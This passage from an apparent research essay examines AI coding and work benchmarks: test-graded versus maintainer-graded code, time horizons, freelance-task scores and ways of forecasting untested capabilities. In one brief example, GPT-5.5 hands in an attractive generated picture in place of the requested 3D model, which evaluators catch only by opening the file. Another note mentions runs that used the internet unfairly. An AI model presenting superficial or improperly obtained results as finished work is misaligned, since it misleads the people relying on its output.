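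METR found that the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error was 5.5, so a 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 20 points. METR called this weak evidence, and further checks weakened it. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. GPT-5 came out late in the period and did poorly on code quality, so including it pulled down the end of the maintainers' trend line. In scikit-learn, maintainers' acceptance rose faster than the test score.

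METR also converted both grades into time horizons:

| Model | Changes that passed the tests, for 95 tasks | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

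Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was roughly seven times as long when graded by tests as when graded by maintainers. If both horizons doubled every 207 days, a sevenfold difference would delay a forecast by about 19 months. Errors in human task times shift forecasts much less. But the maintainer-graded horizons show no steady trend to extrapolate, and SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to estimate either set of horizons precisely. METR considered only the difference in level to be robust.

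The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes show more clearly what was improving. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. The number of changes that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63, so anyone following the test scores would have missed most of that progress. Quality that the tests don't measure can evidently improve, perhaps after a delay.

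### Models of 2026

All five models in METR's study are now out of date. The closest thing to a newer version of the study is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to build, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote the criteria for accepting or refusing a change. A submission that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and the rest get a weighted score for the criteria they meet. Tests check some criteria and a model judge checks others, so no maintainer reads each submission.

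In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. One task asked for a single function to print every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but the warning would be split between two places if somebody later changed where the function sends its text. The maintainer had made this an essential criterion, so the submission failed.

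These scores show that models from the first half of 2026 still often fell short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. They don't show whether the gap between the two graders had narrowed since METR's study, because a submission can also score zero for code that doesn't work. Cognition sells a coding agent, and it keeps the tasks private, which makes its results harder for others to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports scores on the hardest 100 tasks from a revised version, which gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly.

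Better tests could remove part of the disagreement between tests and people. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that an independent judge disputed 32.4% of the grades from SWE-Bench Pro's inherited tests, but only 1.4% of those from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with handwritten tests. More accurate tests of what a program does still wouldn't catch working code with a clumsy structure, such as the split warning in FrontierCode.

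#### What happens in real projects

Agents now submit so many pull requests that researchers can study how they fare without setting up an experiment. Counting merges isn't enough to show how people grade this work, because pull requests are often merged without a human grade. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or reviews only from other agents, though maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a comment.

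*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. This modest difference fits METR's suspicion that a model with feedback could fix much of what maintainers reject in a first attempt. However, the number of rounds doesn't measure reviewers' time, since a round may take five minutes or an hour.

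Other evidence suggests that AI-written code is not generally worse than code written by people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people in the same projects, and followed the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from people. But agents and people may have worked on different tasks, and any review before merging would have removed some of the worst changes. The finding is therefore compatible with METR's, which concerns changes that nobody has yet filtered or revised.

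### Time to finish the work

A maintainer's verdict on a first draft doesn't show whether the draft was worth having. METR tested this more directly in a trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

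METR took the 18 issues in its first grading study from this trial, so the results can be compared. A typical issue takes 1.3 hours (78 minutes), or about 93 minutes with the 19% slowdown. METR estimates that repairing the model's draft takes 42 of those minutes. That leaves about 50 minutes for writing instructions, waiting and reading the result, which seems a lot. METR's staff could see the finished solution when they estimated repair times, so the true times may well be longer. The trial's developers also worked alongside the AI instead of handing over whole tasks, so poor drafts explain at most part of the slowdown. METR said only that the gap between tests and maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

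In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

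METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the keenest AI users didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much.

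Asking developers how much AI speeds them up can't replace the trial, given how wrong they were in 2025. Infobae reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because a whole company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

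### From code written to software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of a gain in writing code survives until a project releases software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They looked at effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimentation had passed:

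| Output | Autocomplete alone | Added by agents that developers supervise | All tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times the earlier level |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
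| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

AI tools make code longer, so the lines of code exaggerate the gain. That can't explain why the effect keeps shrinking between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues argue that each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing and planning, which AI has increased much less. If output at one stage rises by a factor *A*, their model gives the next stage a rise of

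[θ · *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the one before, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Given that autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files (1.51 observed) and, after four more stages, 1.09 times as many releases (1.10 observed).

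With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because human effort at the later stages would still limit them. The good fit isn't strong evidence for the model, since Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to match five results. Agents raised output at the middle stages by more than the formula predicts, probably because they help with those stages directly. As tools take over more of the later work, releases could start to catch up with the growth in code.

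Developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make the tool look better than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did. The effect on releases is less certain: it was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for two other agents, with wide margins of error. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,000 developers, found a much smaller effect on activity. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US and raised online code contributions by 3.6%.

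Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together collected roughly as many ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps weren't good enough or people didn't find them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which.

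METR's maintainers graded the same work a second time. A count of releases doesn't do that, and it could stay the same even if a project put more improvements into each release. Evidence from inside companies points more directly at reviewers. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a study of more than 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After the companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which teams completed planned tasks and features didn't change significantly. Pull requests took 49% longer to merge, and the share in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. Most of the companies used AI for some reviewing by March 2026, but people still wrote more than three quarters of the review comments.

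## How performance differs between easy-to-check and hard-to-specify tasks

METR used both tests and maintainer reviews to grade the same code, but most other evidence compares different tasks, which may also differ in ways unrelated to how easy they are to check.

A gap between kinds of task, like the gap between graders, can stay constant or grow. Suppose the 50% time horizon is *R* times as long on easy-to-verify tasks as on hard-to-specify ones, and both double every *D* months. Performance on the hard-to-specify tasks then trails by

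*D* · log₂ *R*

months, and this delay never changes. With a 20-fold gap and a doubling time of four months, it is about 17 months. If the horizon on hard-to-specify tasks took eight months to double instead, the gap would grow eightfold every two years.

### Sixteen kinds of messiness

In their 2025 paper on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues noticed that models struggled when a task gave them no clear feedback. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the model to guess a hidden function, with a penalty for each probe. To test this impression, METR checked every task of a minute or longer in its suite for 16 properties that make real work messier than a test. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has.

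Four of the 16 properties concern specification or checking:

- The task has no fully automatic scoring.
- The instructions leave out some of what counts towards the score.
- A result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its purpose.
- The model has no ready way to check its answer while it works.

Most of the other factors in the messiness score are different kinds of difficulty, such as limited resources, mistakes the model can't undo, and opponents that exploit its errors. A task can therefore score high without being especially hard to specify.

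After allowing for task length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. A task with a messiness score of 6 would have a success rate about 24 points lower than an equally long task with a score of 3, close to the suite's average of 3.2. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length didn't explain.

Performance improved at much the same rate on both kinds of task. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner groups. METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

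This is the best evidence that the gap is in the level of performance, but it covers only mildly messy tasks. No task scored above 8 for messiness, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the linear relationship held that far, the success rate on the paper would be 47 to 96 percentage points lower than on an average task of the same length, and a 96-point drop is hardly possible. METR also chose the messiness properties partly because current models seemed to struggle with them, which probably exaggerates their effect.

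In a small experiment, METR made the task of finding a fact in a collection of research documents messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names and no longer telling the solver which report to look in. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report" when the file's name contained "ARA", and o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. This is weak evidence because it comes from one task, but it shows that messiness can slow people down without making a model less successful.

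### Gaps between fields

All of METR's tasks came from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons in other fields from nine existing benchmarks. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating websites or desktop programs as a person does were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate.

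A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at four months per doubling. METR also described computer use as about two years behind. The estimate is rough because the desktop benchmark gave only overall scores, so METR had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as it did in its own suite.

This gap is larger than most estimates of the effect of easy checking, and checking is unlikely to explain it. METR noted that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, in both computer use and programming. The desktop benchmark's own error analysis attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

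Tesla's self-driving software was the one clear case of slower progress, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, a horizon would grow 8-fold in five years, compared with about 33,000-fold at a doubling time of four months. But METR used a different method for the Tesla data, and driving differs from office work in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of checkability.

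METR also suspected that researchers create benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would hide the fields where progress is slow. The benchmarks left out most of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

### A twentyfold gap within software

In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that models' 50% horizon now seemed about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he considered a factor well over 100 plausible. METR's tasks have automatic scoring too, so he was mostly comparing tasks that a model can check and improve step by step with tasks where this is harder.

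As of 1 March, he estimated that the horizon on the easily checked tasks was between a month and several years, if the model had a budget of about what a person would cost. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks, near the bottom of his range. A horizon of three working years would be about 500 times METR's estimate.

The estimate rests partly on Greenblatt's trials with two large software projects and an AI research task. He thought each software project would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and judged that the models had done 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low in both projects. On the research task, he estimated the models' progress at a few days to a little over a week. He had spent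 an hour or two writing guidance for the software projects, and sometimes had to tell the models to keep going.

He also cited some results in cybersecurity and a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. A compiler is a program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

A time horizon is based on the tasks a model completes, whereas Greenblatt estimated how much work the models had done on projects they hadn't finished. A model that does a year's work on a ten-year project has failed the project by METR's definition. His trials are good evidence that models can now produce a lot of working software unattended, but they don't measure a 50% horizon.

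Greenblatt also believes that progress on easily checked tasks is already faster than exponential, because a model that can notice and fix its mistakes can keep going almost indefinitely, while models' judgement about unclear cases is improving substantially more slowly. However, he thought that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap was not growing quickly. These are impressions from his own work with the models. His revision from 4 to 20 doesn't show a growing gap either, because he predicted the 4 and never measured it.

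#### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

Greenblatt expected support from forthcoming work by METR and Epoch AI. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported preliminary results in April, and the full benchmark followed in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI lets the model run the original on any input, read the documentation and try its own version on some of the tests. The rebuilt program has to produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden tests that make up 34% of the total on average. Few tasks are easier to specify, because running the original program gives the correct output for any input.

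Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its developers believe the job would take a person 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is a failure under the benchmark's strict rule, but Epoch AI considers it near-perfect.

The gotree result is compatible with Greenblatt's factor of 20 but can't confirm it. METR has not published a horizon for Opus 4.7, so the closest comparison is Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. At 40 hours a week, the job would take a person 80 to 680 hours, or 7 to 57 times that horizon. METR's uncertainty range for the horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours, which widens the multiple to between about 1 and 130. Epoch AI also singled out gotree as a success, so the result doesn't show how often the model fails at tasks of that size, which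 a horizon depends on.

Models still fail on the largest tasks, even with a nearly perfect specification. At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none fully rebuilt any of the largest. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

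### A port and two research questions

Two cases from July 2026 show the contrast. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used AI agents to move it to another programming language in 11 days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

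Both cases involved a lot of programming, which the agents could do. The port had an existing program to match, so Sumner could compare the old version's behaviour with the new one's. An answer to a research question has no such reference, so somebody has to decide which experiments would settle the question and whether the results mean anything.

The cases also differ in other ways. Sumner knew his program thoroughly and could steer the work, while the research agents had to do more on their own. Researchers may also prefer their own approach when judging answers to a question they have already worked on. Three results can't show how often either kind of work succeeds, especially since one was a success chosen because it was remarkable.

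Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to rewrite working programs in another language, gives a better idea of how often such ports succeed. At the end of October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest score, 69.8%. Models are good at this kind of work, but a port as successful as Bun's is far from guaranteed.

### Paid freelance work

The broadest test of work without an answer key is a benchmark of real freelance projects, introduced by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Remote Labor Index*. Each project includes the original client's instructions and files. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the paid professional's, and a project counts as automated if the model's version is at least as good.

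| Date | Best model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at release | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure is from Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The next-best model in November, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, so the latest jump depends on one model.

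Better elicitation explains part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was satisfactory or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word processed.

One example shows why these projects are hard to check. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen. The evaluators had to open the 3D file to discover this.

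Yet the kinds of project that models do best are not always the easiest to check. Models do well at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and gathering data, according to Welingelichte Kringen. They do worst when many files have to be consistent with each other, as in a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side, and they often fail at programming too. If performance depended only on how easy the work is to check, we would expect models to do much better at programming than at logos.

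Scores for the same models on different benchmarks fit the expected pattern better. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work with verifiable outcomes, GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4%. Both scored about half that on the freelance projects, at 20.8% and 21.3%. Astra scored 67.7% on the code-migration benchmark. But nobody matched these tasks for difficulty, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from how easy the tasks are to check.

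#### Which kind of work is improving faster

Leading models solved 56% of the software benchmark MirrorCode at its launch. Those from a year earlier would have solved about 30%, according to its developers, whom Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 466*. The best score on freelance work rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine months. The software score rose by twice as many percentage points (26 against 13), but the freelance score grew sixfold, while the software score less than doubled.

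Neither comparison is fair, because a score near zero can multiply quickly while gaining few points, and a score in the middle of the range can gain many points while growing by only a small factor. Converting both scores to odds (successes per failure) partly corrects for this. The odds of success rose about sevenfold on the freelance projects and threefold on MirrorCode. Some of the freelance gain came from the better setup, and the two benchmarks may have different mixtures of easy and difficult tasks. Still, it would be hard to argue from these numbers that progress is slower on work that needs human judgement.

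The Center for AI Safety says the freelance score doubles every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. That rate can't last, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

Freelance projects are also easier to specify than much other work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A client has already decided what to commission and written it down. The projects involve no conversations with the client, and none last for months. Rapid progress on them may therefore not extend to jobs that consist mostly of deciding what to do.

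### Other explanations for the gap

Tasks that are easy to check tend to have other advantages as well, and most of the comparisons above can't separate them.

#### Human time as a yardstick

Greenblatt's factor of 20 is a ratio between two lengths of human time, so it is meaningful only if human time tracks difficulty for models on both kinds of task. In METR's suite, human time tracks difficulty on average, but only loosely. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

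One of METR's own coding issues required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in less than five minutes, but Kwa and colleagues found that models failed it in all 30 runs. Conversely, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* notes that models quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. The time horizon can vary by many orders of magnitude depending on the task.

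On the freelance projects, however, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse when the work had taken people longer, and perhaps did slightly better. The models could not transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Nobody can therefore calculate a time horizon for this work, or say how many times shorter it is than the horizon for software.

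The METR figure in the ratio is also based on little data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons during 2025. METR had added longer tasks by the time Greenblatt made his comparison, but its estimate for Opus 4.6 was still very uncertain.

#### Work that splits into pieces

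A very large software project may consist of many short jobs. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. If a project splits in the same way, saying it would take a person years exaggerates how hard it is for a model.

Splitting a long project into pieces helps much more when the model can check each piece. Suppose a project has 100 separate pieces and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. If tests reveal every faulty piece and the model can try each piece up to three times, the chance of getting a given piece right rises to 99.9%, and the chance for the whole project rises to about 90%.

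MirrorCode lies somewhere in between. Epoch AI argues that a model without the source code has to devise a structure for the whole program and can't translate it piece by piece. But gotree has more than 40 commands, and once a model has found a workable structure, it can presumably add many of them one at a time.

#### Familiar code

The programs in MirrorCode are open source, so models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of being memorised and failed to rebuild some that did. It concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed. Greenblatt adds a little evidence that models can do large tasks without memorised solutions, reporting that some of those he had seen them accomplish had no solutions on the internet.

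Knowing a particular program is only part of the advantage, since models have also seen far more code than, say, floor plans with matching 3D models. MirrorCode could help measure this. For its leaderboard, models write most programs in both Go, a common language, and Ada, which appears much less often in training data. The tests are equally good in both languages, so any drop in success rate from Go to Ada would show how much familiarity with the language matters.

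#### Where developers direct their effort

It is again hard to separate the effect of developers' choices from that of easy checking. If developers started working on computer use later, that would explain why the horizon was far shorter but grew just as fast. A late start explains self-driving less well, because progress was slow even though Tesla worked on it for years, but driving also requires much higher reliability than a benchmark does.

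Greenblatt thinks good judgement comes mostly from a model's initial training on text, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it doesn't carry over well between fields. If he is right, models will improve slowly at hard-to-specify work until developers find a way to train them on it directly. The freelance scores could be an early sign that developers have begun to do this, but better general abilities and better software around the models would have raised those scores too.

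## Whether a capability can be forecast before it has a test

Newman's claim that forecasters can't predict a capability without a test comes down to a short argument:

1. A forecast of a capability needs a record of its past values.
2. Only an evaluation can provide that record.
3. Therefore, nobody can forecast a capability that has no evaluation.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A forecaster may not need a record if results on other tests are a good enough guide. Somebody could also create the record now by writing a test and running it on old models.

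### Predicting one test from others

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed July 2026 scores on 12 benchmarks. Among the 96 model configurations with all 12 scores (one model can appear at several reasoning settings), every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.79, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both benchmarks rank the models identically.

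A correlation that high still allows large prediction errors. If two tests have a correlation of *r*, and scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best prediction for the second test is *r* times the score on the first, and the typical error is √(1 − *r*²). When *r* is 0.8, the typical error is 0.6 standard deviations.

Suppose scores on the second test average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 20. A forecaster who knows nothing about a model can only predict 50, and will typically be off by 20 points. If the model scored one standard deviation above average on the first test, the prediction rises to 66 and the typical error falls to 12 points. The 95% range still runs from about 42 to 90.

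Combining several tests works better. Four of Zhu's benchmarks are meant to resemble paid work or jobs with many steps and tools. Zhu predicted scores on each of these from the other 11 benchmarks. Predictions from a model's average score on those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation between models and had an error of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.74 for predictions from release date and scale alone.

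Researchers have also used factor analysis to estimate how many distinct abilities produce these correlations. The method looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. Charles Spearman developed the idea in 1904 for tests taken by people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation between 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zhu cites other analyses that found three factors or eight, and notes that the number depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors. Using three factors instead of a plain average reduced Zhu's error only from 0.47 to 0.43 with the methods that fitted best.

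Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied the same idea to 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Public scores existed for only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model accounted for most of the differences in scores. One tracks general capability, and the other separates models that are relatively stronger at coding and long documents from those that are relatively stronger at web search and competition mathematics. Their program, BenchPress, uses this pattern to fill in missing scores. When they hid half of each model's scores, it predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

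Another test simulated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, BenchPress learned only from older models and then received a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points after one score, 4.8 after five and 2.6 after ten. These figures understate the prediction error, because the scores that BenchPress received count as predictions with no error. If a model had 25 scores and BenchPress received ten, 40% of the errors would automatically be zero.

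Predictions of this kind go back to the observational scaling laws that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Earlier scaling laws predicted performance from a model's size and training. Ruan and colleagues instead summarised each model by a few numbers calculated from its scores on standard benchmarks, and used them to predict other abilities, including how well the model works as an agent.

All of these methods need other models' scores on the test they predict, so none of them refutes Newman. Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each target. Zhu left a benchmark out of the inputs but used other models' scores on it to fit the prediction. BenchPress covers only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, and its errors grew when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed most of a benchmark's scores. The methods can save a developer from having to run an existing test on a new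 model, but they can't forecast how well a model will do work that no model has been tested on.

### Whether the correlations extend to untested work

A forecaster could argue that an untested capability will probably follow the general pattern, since every tested one does. The evidence for this is weakest for capabilities that differ most from existing tests.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) points out that scores on other benchmarks are poor predictors of scores on a benchmark that resembles none of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly found that predictions got worse when they hid the benchmarks most correlated with the one being predicted (those with a correlation of at least 0.85). Hiding all the benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference. So a forecaster can't choose which old tests will predict a new one by topic alone. The useful tests are those whose scores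 correlate with scores on the new test, and finding them requires scores on the new test.

Zhu's result has a similar limit. When he predicted one of the four benchmarks for paid work, his inputs included the other three. He never left out all four at once, which would have been closer to forecasting performance on a kind of work that has no test. He writes that a benchmark for something the existing benchmarks don't represent needs an external criterion, such as performance on real professional tasks.

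#### Ranks, levels and single tasks

Even when results on two tests are perfectly correlated, the scores can be very different. Two tests could rank models identically even if every model scored between 80% and 90% on one and between 0% and 5% on the other. METR's comparison of fields found a milder case, in which horizons were far shorter for computer use than for programming but grew at similar rates. A forecaster who had only the programming results could have guessed how fast the computer-use horizons grew but would have greatly overestimated their length.

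*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) predicted agents' scores on eight benchmarks from small selections of their tasks, and found that rankings could be predicted more consistently than the scores themselves. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every setup tested. The predictions explained at most 90% of the variation in actual scores, and this fell to 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and 54% when Ndzomga split the agents at random. Rankings are enough for choosing between two agents, but forecasting when AI will be able to do a job requires predicting the scores.

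Most people want to know about particular jobs, and these are harder to predict than benchmark averages. Within Ndzomga's benchmarks, the average correlation between two tasks was only 0.03 to 0.30. Averages hide this. If any two tasks have a correlation of *c*, the averages of two separate sets of *n* tasks have a correlation of

*nc* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

With a *c* of 0.1 and 50 tasks in each set, the correlation between the two averages is 0.85. A model's average on one set therefore predicts its average on the other quite well, even though its success on one task barely predicts its success on another. A high correlation between benchmarks is thus little help in forecasting whether a model will manage any single untested task.

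#### How much of the correlation is progress over time

Larger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, which alone produces high correlations between benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) removed the part of each score that model size would predict, and according to Zhu, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula for the typical error, a forecaster comparing models of similar size would have an error of 0.88 standard deviations instead of 0.77, only slightly better than the error of 1 expected with no information.

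For recent models, whose sizes are mostly secret, Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is wide enough that there may have been no real fall.

A forecaster looking years ahead doesn't need to remove this shared progress, because it is what they want to predict. If newer models have improved at everything tested, they have probably improved at some untested things too. The correlations support a forecast that an untested capability will improve, but not a forecast of when it will reach a useful level.

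#### What a single result adds

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows which piece of information is missing. It puts many benchmarks on one scale by assuming that model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* is

σ(α*_b_* · (*C_m_* − *D_b_*))

where σ is the logistic function from METR's curve, *C_m_* is the model's general capability, *D_b_* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α*_b_* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Existing tests provide an estimate of *C_m_*. But *D_b_* and α*_b_* belong to the new benchmark, so nobody can estimate them until a model takes it.

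One result may then be enough, if the forecaster assumes a value for α*_b_*. With α*_b_* at 1, a score of 10% puts the model 2.2 units below the benchmark's difficulty. If general capability rises by 1.1 units a year, the best model should reach 50% in two years. The forecaster takes the rate of progress from the general trend, so they don't need a long record of the capability itself, provided that the capability improves in step with the index. A capability that developers neglect might improve more slowly.

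### Forecasts from a description

Two methods come closer to forecasting without any scores on the target. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asked models to predict existing benchmark results from only a written description of each test. On 1,523 results from 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.8 points on average. Predictions this accurate would usually separate an easy test from a very hard one, but if the predicted score were 50%, the actual score could easily be 35% or 65%.

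Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, predicted whether a model would succeed on individual questions. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding what another person believes. Most scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model rated more than 16,000 questions on these scales. The researchers then compared the ratings with 15 models' results to give each model an ability level on every scale.

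One way to predict whether a model will solve a new question is to compare the model's abilities with the question's demands. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question requires 4. On new tasks and new benchmarks, a predictor based on these ratings did better than predictors based only on the wording of the questions.

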